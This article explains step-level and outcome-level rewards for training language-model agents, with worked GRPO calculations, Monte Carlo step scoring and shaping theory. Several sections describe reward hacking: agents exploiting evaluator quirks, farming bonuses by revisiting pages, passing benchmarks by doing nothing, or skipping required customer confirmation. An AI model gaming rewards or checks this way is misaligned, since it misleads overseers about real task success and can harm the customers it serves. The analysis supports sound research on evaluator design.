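# Step-level and outcome-level rewards for language-model agents: how well each generalises, and what errors in step evaluators cost

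## How agents are rewarded for steps and for outcomes

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns. It searches a website, runs a command or calls a booking system, then reads the result and picks its next action. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an algorithm makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. The procedure can rate only the final result, or it can rate each step as well. Researchers first argued over this choice in mathematics, where human labellers marked solutions line by line. They now argue over it for agents, whose actions can change things outside the model.

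*WebShop* (2022), by Yao, Chen and colleagues, describes a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches an instruction in plain English. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The agent searches, clicks on a result, selects a colour and presses the buy button. The shop computes a reward only after the purchase. The instruction corresponds to four requirements: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price limit. The reward is the fraction of these that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that is lower when the product is the wrong type altogether. An agent that buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in grey for 80 dollars therefore gets 3/4.

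Suppose this agent ran a sensible search, opened a page for leather boots by mistake, went back, opened the right sneaker and pressed buy without choosing the colour. Under outcome scoring, the whole run gets 0.75, so the good steps and the mistakes all receive the same score. Under step scoring, the search might get 0.9, the boots 0.2, the way back 0.8, the sneaker 0.9 and the purchase 0.3 (invented figures). The two low scores show where the agent went wrong. But if whatever assigns these scores tends to overrate, say, opening product descriptions, training will produce an agent that opens a lot of them.

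This raises two questions. Do step rewards help agents do better on tasks outside their training? And what harm results when the step scores are wrong, or when an agent can raise them without doing the task any better?

### Terms

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song et al., 2024) formalises the agent's task. The agent receives an instruction u. At turn t it takes an action a_t and receives an observation o_t, such as a page of search results. Each action-observation pair is a step. The trajectory, or rollout, is the complete record (u, a_1, o_1, …, a_n, o_n) of one attempt. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the record so far. An outcome reward is one number for the entire trajectory, based on its final result. A step reward, also called a process reward or a turn-level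 reward, is a number for a single step. Written mathematical solutions contain no observations, so there a step is one line of reasoning.

An outcome checker decides whether the final result is right. It can be a software test, an exact match against a known answer, or another model. A step evaluator produces the step rewards. It can be a rule in code, a general model prompted to give a verdict, or a process reward model (PRM), which is trained specifically to score steps.

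An agent's step can include reasoning as well as an action. The prompts in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) contain the task, the number of steps taken so far, the agent's latest actions and observations, and the current observation. They instruct the agent to reason before giving a single action. If a step reward applies to the reasoning and the action together, rewarding a good action also reinforces any muddled reasoning before it.

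### Three test environments

WebShop contains 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions. Because it gives partial credit, papers report both the average reward and the share of perfect purchases. These can differ widely. The best agent of 2022 averaged 62.4 out of 100 but made a perfect purchase only 28.7% of the time.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents six types of household task in text, such as putting a hot potato on the countertop. The agent types commands to do things like go to a cabinet or heat a potato, and it either succeeds or fails at the task.

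*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. The agent talks to another language model playing the customer, follows a written company policy, and calls tools that read and change a database. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the annotated one and the agent's replies contain any required information, and 0 otherwise. A successor, Tau2-Bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

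### From a score to a change in the model

A reward has no effect until an algorithm turns it into a change in the policy. Much of the recent work on agents uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another by computing an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

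Training makes the text that the model produced in a trajectory more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The larger the advantage's absolute value, the stronger the effect.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the sneaker task and only a perfect purchase counts as a success, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the success and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. (Software that uses the n − 1 form of the standard deviation gets +1.5 and −0.5.) Every action in the successful attempt receives the same +1.73, including any spent looking at the leather boots.

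With pass/fail rewards the formula has a simpler form, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) use in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*: a success gets √(failures/successes) and a failure gets −√(successes/failures). A lone success among 16 attempts gets +3.87, while a success in an evenly split group gets +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this uneven weighting to the division by the standard deviation, which gives larger advantages to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Because the formula uses only the numbers of successes and failures, a correct guess gets the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning in the same group. For agents that answer questions by searching, Wang and colleagues point out that a trajectory full of redundant or invalid searches earns the same credit as a clean one if both end on the right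 answer.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The model learns nothing from the four complete trajectories, even if one of them got as far as the right shoe. Four successes also give advantages of 0. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts. They are common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all four attempts in 66% of groups.

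One response is to keep sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure, as *State2State* (2026) does up to a fixed budget. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting both takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the chance of success. That is about 10 attempts at a success rate of 10%, and the same formula gives about 100 at 1%.

Step rewards can also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails. One version of GRPO pools all the step rewards in a group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then gives each step the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the end. Suppose two failed attempts have two steps each, with step rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 in attempt A and 0.1 and 0.1 in attempt B. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.346, so the normalised rewards are +1.73 and −0.58 in A,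 and −0.58 twice in B. A's opening step gets 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, B's opening step gets −1.15, and both final steps get −0.58. Outcome rewards would have given all four steps zero, because both attempts failed. Whether the +1.15 helps the agent depends on how accurate the 0.9 was.

### Where step scores come from

Most agent environments report only a final result, so researchers have to get step scores another way, such as by paying people to label the steps. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled the steps of each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767 (kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance). Open-ended tasks were the hardest to label consistently, because competent people can disagree about whether an extra search is prudent or pointless. Expert time also limits how many trajectories researchers can label this way.

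Monte Carlo estimation scores steps without a labeller. A model finishes the task several times from the situation right after a step, and the average result becomes the step's score. For example, if an agent has just opened the page of the right sneaker and five continuations from there end with rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, opening the page scores 0.9. Xiong and colleagues use this method in WebShop and ALFWorld, with five continuations per step from a fixed copy of the agent trained only on expert demonstrations. The final step gets the actual outcome reward. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) applies the idea to mathematics and distinguishes a soft estimate, the share of continuations that reach the right answer, from a hard estimate, which counts a step as good if at least one continuation does.

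The number of runs grows quickly. A 20-turn trajectory with five continuations from every step except the last needs 95 further runs. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using a binary search to find the first mistake. If any continuation from the midpoint of a solution reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise it moves to the first half. This assumes that a solution never recovers from a mistake, which is doubtful for an agent that can press the back button. A more basic problem for agents is that Monte Carlo estimation requires returning to an earlier state. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, observe that an agent cannot do this after sending an email or deleting a file.

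Sampling noise is one of two sorts of error in Monte Carlo scores. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that repeating a handful of continuations would give a different count of successes. With five pass/fail continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. More continuations shrink this noise for soft estimates but can make hard estimates more lenient. With eight continuations, a step that leaves only a 10% chance of success still has a 57% chance of being marked good because at least one continuation succeeds.

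Running more continuations does not remove the other error, because the method measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step was correct. A strong model can recover from a bad step, and a weak model can fail after a good one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels on mathematical solutions, using seven different models to write the continuations. The labels matched the human verdicts on only 61% to 67% of steps, and those from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, matched on 63%. Similarly, if an agent shopping for sneakers opens the page for leather boots, it has made a mistake, but the step's Monte Carlo score stays high because the agent is still about as likely to end up with the right sneakers. That score may satisfy someone who cares only about the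 purchase, but not someone who also cares about wasted steps or what the agent does on the way.

A prompted judge takes less human effort. A general model reads the trajectory and assesses whether each step was good. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) presents an agent method of this kind that needs only a question to ask a model. Each judgment requires a model call, and judges that write out their reasoning are slower still. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also covers judges that use a rubric, an explicit list of criteria. A rubric makes the verdicts easier to audit, but if it leaves out an important requirement, the policy can learn to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect the missing one.

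Rules in code cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) contains a good example for ALFWorld, though there it serves to analyse training methods and not to reward them. A step counts as advancing if the agent takes the object it needs, heats, cools or cleans it, puts it in its target place, or uses the desk lamp. A step counts as wasted if the environment answers "Nothing happens", or if the agent, before it has found the object, goes back to a place it has already visited. Returning to the target place is exempt. The need for an exemption hints at the weakness of rules, which is that they cover only the cases their author thought of. An agent that returns to open a cabinet it had left shut would also be wasting a step under this rule. (Adding bonuses to a reward by such rules is an old practice called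 reward shaping, and it has its own theory.)

The remaining option is to derive step scores from outcome labels. Some methods find states that recur across several attempts at the same task and compare what followed from different actions there. Others compute the scores from a model that has already been trained. Oh and colleagues score an action by the log of the ratio between the probabilities assigned to it by a model after reinforcement learning and by its predecessor from before. They prove that, for an optimal policy under the usual penalty for straying from the predecessor, this score times a constant equals the action's advantage, even when the environment responds at random. The method requires access to both models, but no labels or extra training. Real models are not optimal, though, and the score's usefulness depends on the choice of predecessor. If the predecessor is too distant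 from the trained model, the ratio mostly reflects general differences between the two, and if it is too close, there is hardly any signal.

Errors in the outcome labels carry over into scores of this kind and into Monte Carlo scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses this dependence by trying to remove the need for correct final answers.

### Noise, bias and loopholes

A step evaluator can make several kinds of error, and its accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Random error, like the sampling noise in Monte Carlo estimates, scatters scores around the right value.

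Constant bias shifts all scores by the same amount. In the simplest case, this doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. Adding 0.3 to each of the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 also raises their mean by 0.3, so the advantages remain +1.73 and −0.58. Constant bias does matter if a training method adds up raw step scores. An undeserved 0.1 per step then adds 2.0 to the total for a 20-step trajectory but only 0.5 for a five-step one, which rewards the agent for taking unnecessary steps.

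An exploitable quirk is an error that makes an evaluator score a behaviour too highly when the policy can learn to produce that behaviour. Using such a quirk to raise the measured reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. An evaluator can be accurate on average and still have an exploitable quirk, because the behaviour may rarely occur in the trajectories used to test the evaluator.

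Outcome checkers also have loopholes. In some Tau-Bench tasks, the right course is to leave the database unchanged, for instance because company policy forbids the refund the customer wants. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the original Tau-Bench experiments, passed about 35% of the airline tasks. The problem persists in the benchmark's successor, Tau2-Bench. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 24, all airline tasks, where doing nothing passes the database comparison. Yao and colleagues warned in the original Tau-Bench paper that an agent can also earn full reward for processing a return without the customer confirmation that company policy requires. Step and outcome rewards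 are therefore both imperfect, but step rewards add another possible source of error and give the agent being trained many more scores per trajectory to exploit.

### Training with an evaluator and choosing with one

Many papers test a step evaluator without training any policy on it. They sample several complete answers from a fixed model, select the one the evaluator scores highest, and measure how often it is correct. This test, called best-of-N selection, takes much less compute than a training run, but it doesn't measure how well a policy would learn from the evaluator's scores.

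In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the PRMs that were better at finding wrong steps were slightly worse at choosing answers, even before any policy training. They trained PRMs on three kinds of labels: Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 samples, a judge model's labels for the same samples, and human labels for 264,000 others. On a test that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, the F1 scores (here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) were 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels, 46.5 for judge labels and 56.5 for human labels. When the same PRMs chose among eight answers, the order reversed, with average accuracies of 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%. These differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues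 attribute the reversal to models often reaching right answers through flawed steps. Selection counts only the answer, so an evaluator that tolerates those flaws is not penalised.

An evaluator has to be more robust for training than for selection. In selection the policy is fixed, so the worst the evaluator can do is choose badly among a few candidates. In training, every update moves the policy towards whatever scores well, and the next batch of trajectories comes from the updated policy. A loophole that appears in one trajectory in a thousand will rarely affect a choice among eight, but over enough updates it can become the agent's normal behaviour. Consistent with this, the survey by Liu and colleagues reports that PRMs often beat outcome reward models, which score whole solutions, at selecting answers in multi-step reasoning, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less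 clear and outcome rewards sometimes win. Success at selection is therefore weak evidence of success in training. This applies to the log-ratio scores of Oh and colleagues, whose experiments cover selection, predicting failure and locating errors in finished trajectories.

### What "generalises" can mean

The weakest claim about generalisation is that a policy does well on unseen tasks, meaning new tasks in an environment where it trained. A stronger claim is that it does well on out-of-domain tasks, which come from an environment or subject absent from its training. Papers use these terms inconsistently, most confusingly for ALFWorld. It has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets: 140 "seen" tasks in rooms that occur in training, with the objects rearranged, and 134 "unseen" tasks in new rooms with different layouts. The second set tests unseen tasks as defined here, because the six task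 types and the commands are the same as in training. For example, an agent that has learned to heat a potato in one kitchen has to heat something in another. Shridhar and colleagues nevertheless describe this set as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation, and Xiong and colleagues call it out-of-domain. A good result on it does not show that the agent would do well in a different environment, such as an online shop.

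Out-of-domain tests also differ in how far they are from the training task. Yao and colleagues tested agents trained in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, on amazon.com and ebay.com. The sites were new but the task was still shopping, and the agents did about as well as in the simulation.

Generalisation can also refer to how well the evaluator scores steps on material unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. This is separate from the policy's generalisation, because the agent is usually tested without the evaluator. An evaluator that works only in WebShop could still train an agent whose skills carry over to other shops, and a broadly competent evaluator can train an agent that learns nothing beyond its own environment. Evaluators can also have to score unfamiliar material when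 the tasks stay the same, because the policy changes during training and its later trajectories may look quite different from the ones the evaluator learned to score.

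## What theory says about the two kinds of reward and about errors in them

For a 20-step task, an outcome reward supplies one number and step rewards supply 20. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the data meet a standard coverage condition, learning from outcomes takes more trajectories only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps, H. The conventional view that it must take vastly more data, perhaps exponentially more as tasks get longer, is therefore not true in general. However, agents' data may not meet the coverage condition.

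### How much data each kind of reward needs

The result concerns offline learning, where some policy has already collected the trajectories and the learner cannot gather more. Each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these. A learner that sees only the sums can fit a model of step rewards whose totals match them, use the model to fill in the missing step rewards, and then run any algorithm designed for step rewards. When it uses the fitted model to predict how well a new policy would do, the error is at most a constant times

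H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C measures coverage. To hold the error fixed, N has to grow like H³. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, while an exponential such as 2^H would be about a million.

If C is 10, the new policy never takes any action in any situation more than ten times as often as the data-collecting policy did. Suppose the data-collecting policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is only 2. But the data-collecting policy would produce the new policy's complete trajectory only about once in a million runs, so the ratio for complete trajectories is about a million. The conventional view was that this much larger ratio is the one that matters.

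Surprisingly, matching the totals is enough for the proof. A fitted model could overrate every search by 0.3 and underrate every purchase by 0.3, and its totals would still be right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors mostly cancel for the new policy too. Many trajectories pass through the same situation, and what happens afterwards does not depend on how the agent got there, so the data combine many beginnings with many endings. The totals can match across all these combinations only if the error before the situation and the error after it are both nearly constant.

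But a language-model agent's situation normally includes the whole record so far. Even if an agent that opened the leather boots and went back sees the same search page as one that never opened them, their records differ, so they are never in the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the situation includes the entire text, covering every step is essentially as demanding as covering every trajectory. The exponential saving then disappears. Their theorem helps with agents only to the extent that a learner can treat different histories as equivalent.

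Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data outcome labels require. With outcome labels, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for step rewards. (Their outcomes range up to H instead of 1, so these exponents are not comparable with the H³ above.) The extra factor of H appears even in a chain with one situation per step, two actions and fully predictable transitions, so it comes purely from compressing H rewards into one number. For a 20-step task, outcome labels require roughly 20 times as many trajectories. But each trajectory with step rewards needs 20 labels instead of one, so someone paying per label would pay about the same either way.

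All of this assumes that the outcome reward is a sum. WebShop's reward is roughly a sum, because each requirement the purchase meets adds to it. τ-bench's is not, since one wrong database entry reduces the reward to 0. For outcomes that are 1 only if every step is right, Ren and Xie prove that an outcome-only learner can need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C is at most 2. For example, if a combination lock has 20 two-way switches and only one setting opens it, random attempts succeed about once in a million tries, and every failure looks the same. If each switch is labelled right or wrong after an attempt, a single attempt reveals the whole combination.

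The lock also shows how the exponential result and the polynomial result can both be true. Its outcome becomes a sum if every switch except the last earns 0 and the last earns 1 when all 20 are right. The situation at the last switch then has to include whether the earlier switches were right. Random data almost never reach the situation where they all were, so C rises to about a million, and the difficulty moves from the form of the outcome to the coverage condition.

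Agents in reinforcement learning usually gather their own trajectories, a setting the offline theorems do not cover. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in this setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. If some fixed distribution of data would cover all the candidate policies, their algorithm needs only about H times as many trajectories as a comparable algorithm with step rewards. But they also construct a two-step problem with d unknown parameters where step rewards require about d²/ε² trajectories and outcome rewards require a number exponential in d. The mathematical form of the step rewards makes the problem easy, but summing two of them hides that form. Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can trap the learner in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model.

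In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) makes a different assumption, that every later step blurs the effect of an earlier one, and derives that the number of trajectories needed to judge a step grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, and has a 5% chance of switching at each step. A good first step makes the agent more likely to be on track, but this advantage shrinks by 10% per step, so only 12% of it is left after 20 steps. The number of trajectories needed to detect an advantage is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so judging the first step takes about 68 times as many as judging the last.

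More generally, let η be the fraction of statistical distinguishability that survives each step (0.81 in this example). Outcomes from n trajectories can then be used to evaluate only steps within about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) of the end, where Δ² measures how much a step initially changes the situation. With a million trajectories and Δ² = 0.1, that is 110 steps for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. Running many attempts from the same point helps only to a limited extent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number gives no more information than ten independent attempts. This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because, as Emadi notes, coverage gets exponentially worse with H in this setting.

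Emadi's argument matters less for training than it might seem to. If an early step's effect on success has faded to almost nothing, getting that step wrong barely lowers the chance of success. The exception is an agent that is still improving. While it is weak, it may waste a good start that a better agent would have used, and its outcomes will not show that the start was good.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), addresses the separate problem of training an evaluator and derives a benefit between these extremes. Labelling every line of an n-line solution reduces the number of solutions needed by a factor of about n/ln n, or 6.7 for 20 lines. This requires that different solvers can reach the same answers through different steps. Otherwise outcome labels are just as good, up to a constant. The ratio deserves some caution, because the two error bounds in the theorem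 differ only by a logarithmic factor and do not yield it on their own. However, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8 on mathematics problems averaging 14 lines, where the formula gives 5.4. The benefit is again in solutions rather than labels, since using 6.7 times fewer solutions with 20 labels each still takes three times as many labels.

According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on outcome labels alone to predict whether a solution succeeds has to track the steps only if it cannot guess the result from superficial features and the correctness of the steps largely determines the result. The second condition holds less well for an agent that can press the back button, because it can undo a wrong step and still succeed. There may be no general figure for how much step labels are worth relative to outcome labels. *Stochastic Autoregressive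 Learning* (2026) proves that there is no universal limit on how much seeing the intermediate steps can help, though it studies learning from demonstrated solutions rather than from rewards.

These comparisons are mostly between outcome labels and correct step labels. Real step evaluators make mistakes, and it matters whether those mistakes change which policy scores best.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

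Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, settled this for bonuses added to an existing reward. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, in any way at all. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, pay it a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a trajectory through the situations s_0, s_1, …, s_n, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_(n−1))] = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

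because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every final situation has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s_0). All attempts at a task start from the same situation, so their totals all change by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. (If a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, the bonus becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the same cancellation works.)

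A simple shop might have two pages, a results page with a potential of 0.2 and a product page with a potential of 0.5. An agent earns 0.3 for opening the product page and loses 0.3 for going back, so it gains nothing by moving back and forth between them. If the agent instead received a flat bonus of 0.1 for each visit to the product page, it could collect 2.0 by visiting 20 times without buying anything. That is more than the 1.1 it would get for visiting once and making a correct purchase, which earns an outcome reward of 1. If it had enough turns, its best policy would be to visit 20 times and then buy. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that are not differences in potential. They also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

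A step evaluator whose scores are differences in potential can therefore be very wrong about which situations are promising without changing the best policy. If it gives the leather boots page a potential of 0.9, the agent gains reward when it opens the page and loses the same amount by the time the attempt ends. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, as does adding an equal amount to every step if all attempts have the same length. An error can change the best policy if it applies to particular actions and no later loss cancels it, as with an undeserved bonus for opening product descriptions.

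Even a harmless potential can slow training. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several common algorithms, potential-based bonuses lead to the same updates as using the potentials to set the learner's initial estimates of future reward. A learner that starts with too high an estimate for the boots page may need many attempts to correct it. The online chapter *Reward shaping* also says that potentials can either shorten or lengthen training.

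### Rewarding progress instead of prospects

Monte Carlo scores estimate the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues prove that using them directly as rewards can produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. For example (with invented figures), an agent shopping for a shoe can open the top search result and buy it, which is right 60% of the time, or open the filter menu, where the correct settings always lead to the right shoe. The reference policy that runs the continuations nearly always misuses the menu, so opening it scores only 0.1.

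Taking the top result earns 0.6 for opening it and 0.6 for buying it, or 1.2 in total. Opening the menu earns 0.1 and setting it correctly earns 1.0, or 1.1 in total. The agent learns to take the top result and settle for 60%, because the scores count its expected reward twice.

Rewarding the change in the chance of success fixes this. Suppose the reference policy always takes the top result, so its chance of success at the start is 0.6. Taking the top result earns 0 at both steps. Using the menu earns −0.5 and then +0.9, for a total of +0.4, which matches the improvement from 60% to 100%. These changes are the steps' advantages relative to the reference policy. They equal the outcome reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the reference policy's chance of success as the potential. Jia and colleagues prove that, for any reference policy, even a poor one, the policy that maximises these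 advantages also maximises the outcome reward. Summed over a trajectory, the advantages equal on average the new policy's performance minus the reference policy's, and the reference policy's performance is constant.

That holds for exact advantages. If an evaluator estimates them, the policy that maximises its scores can fall short of the best by up to 2H√C times the evaluator's root-mean-square error, where C now has to cover every possible policy. For H = 20, C = 4 and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, in which the errors at different steps all favour the wrong policy. Small errors need not usually do this much damage, but a low average error guarantees very little over long trajectories.

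The theorem does not specify which reference policy to use. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that it should be a different policy from the one in training. They call it the prover and reward each step for progress, defined as the change in the prover's chance of success. If an agent solves a problem 1% of the time whatever step it takes, its own chances of success cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. With a prover whose chance of success rises from 30% to 50% after one step and falls from 30% to 10% after another, the rewards for those steps are +0.2 and −0.2.

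The strongest available prover isn't necessarily the best, because a prover that recovers from every mistake is as uninformative as one that always fails. Setlur and colleagues prove that even a prover weaker than the policy in training can improve that policy, provided that the prover distinguishes between the policy's steps and is not too misaligned with it. The second condition is needed because a step may be valuable only to a prover that can make use of it.

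Setlur and colleagues trained models, which they call process advantage verifiers, to predict progress. In search over candidate solutions, these were more than 8% more accurate than outcome reward models and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In online reinforcement learning, they gave a sixfold gain in sample efficiency. However, the comparison is with learned models that score whole solutions, not with exact checks of the final answer. The experiments also used reasoning problems, which avoid the difficulty of returning an agent to an earlier state.

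### Random error and systematic error

If an evaluator labels steps as good (1) or bad (0) and gets 20% of each kind wrong at random, good steps average 0.8 and bad steps 0.2, so the expected gap between them shrinks to 60% of its true size. In general, an error rate of q leaves a gap of 1 − 2q. Training still pushes the policy in the right direction, and more data can make up for the weaker signal. The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with its inverse square, so a 20% error rate requires about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). Guo multiplies the benefit of step labels by the same square, (1 − 2q)². At an error rate of 6.5%, the midpoint of Guo's range for PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled mathematical solutions, about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

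Averaging over more data reduces random errors, but no amount of data removes a bias that favours certain behaviour. If random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging over 100 comparable steps reduces it to 0.02, while an undeserved bonus of 0.2 for opening product descriptions stays at 0.2. GRPO does cancel a bias that is the same for every attempt.

Symmetric noise also causes systematic error. The average label in the example equals 0.2 + 0.6 × the true label, so each bad step receives 0.2 on average. If a training method adds up the raw labels, an agent that takes 20 bad steps averages a total of 4.0 instead of the correct 0, and one that finishes in four good steps averages 3.2 instead of 4.

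Averaging also requires the evaluator to make a new error each time it scores the same text. A trained PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors may look random across a test set, but the error on any particular text is fixed, so training on that text repeatedly will not average the error away.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use this fact to work out when step scores can help. Let the reward for an attempt be R = O + βS, where O is the outcome reward, S is the total of the step scores and β is their weight. The attempt's distance from the group mean is then

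R − mean(R) = [O − mean(O)] + β[S − mean(S)]

Squaring this and averaging over the group gives

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(S) + 2β Cov(O, S)

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, O is the same for all of them. The outcome term and the covariance are then both 0, which leaves only β² Var(S). In such groups, step scores supply the entire learning signal, but only if they differ between attempts. A bonus for reaching a subgoal, for example, provides no signal while no attempt reaches it. Li and Shi point out that penalties for clearly bad actions are less likely to have this problem, because early in training some attempts contain such actions and others do not. Penalties are not enough on their own, however, because an agent can avoid them all by doing nothing. In Li and Shi's experiments, training on a penalty without an outcome reward drove task success to zero.

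A small weight β on the step rewards does not limit the harm from a bad evaluator in all-fail groups if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four failed attempts have step totals of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the first attempt's reward is 0.15 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.087, so its advantage is +1.73, the same as if it had been the group's only success. With β = 0.05, both the difference and the standard deviation are ten times smaller, so the advantage is still +1.73. If the 0.6 was a mistake, lowering β has not reduced its effect. Applying β after normalising avoids this.

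In mixed groups, the covariance determines whether the step scores reinforce the outcome or work against it. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, but the evaluator gives it a step total of 0 and each failure a step total of 1. With β = 1, all four rewards are 1 and the advantages are 0, so the evaluator's errors cancel a correct outcome signal.

Potential-based bonuses add up to −Φ(s_0) for every attempt at a task, so Var(S) is 0. The bonuses that are guaranteed to be safe therefore provide no signal when every attempt fails, at least if GRPO compares whole attempts. Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain why, because it shows that the potentials act as starting values for estimates of future reward, and GRPO keeps no such estimates.

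In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) give up part of the guarantee to get a signal. For each task, they list the intermediate results in one reference solution and reward the agent for each one it reaches. A failed attempt keeps this credit, whereas under true potential-based shaping it would lose the credit at the end. An attempt that reaches the final answer gets credit for all the intermediate results, however it got there, so partial progress can never earn more than a full solution.

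Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are then the same as under outcome rewards, provided that some policy reaches the answer every time. Otherwise, they can differ. Suppose the reference solution contains ten results, including the answer. Step rewards would favour a safe approach that always collects nine results but never reaches the answer, which gets 9 points, over a risky one that reaches the answer half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, which gets 5 on average.

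### Optimisation, generalisation and the search for errors

The sample-complexity theorems give the number of trajectories that a well-designed learner would need, which reveals little about whether the usual gradient updates would find a good policy from those trajectories. For a task with n subproblems, each solved with probability p, Fu and colleagues calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio of an outcome-reward update is proportional to p^(n/2). At p = 0.8, this factor falls from 0.11 for 20 subproblems to 0.012 for 40, and compensating for the drop takes about 87 times as many trajectories. With a correct reward for each subproblem, the ratio falls much more slowly and in some tasks even rises with length.

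*h1* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified model of long tasks, in which outcome-only training at full length needs a batch size exponential in the length. It also finds that training on short tasks first and then lengthening them avoids the exponential batch size, as step rewards do. These results are compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, who suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

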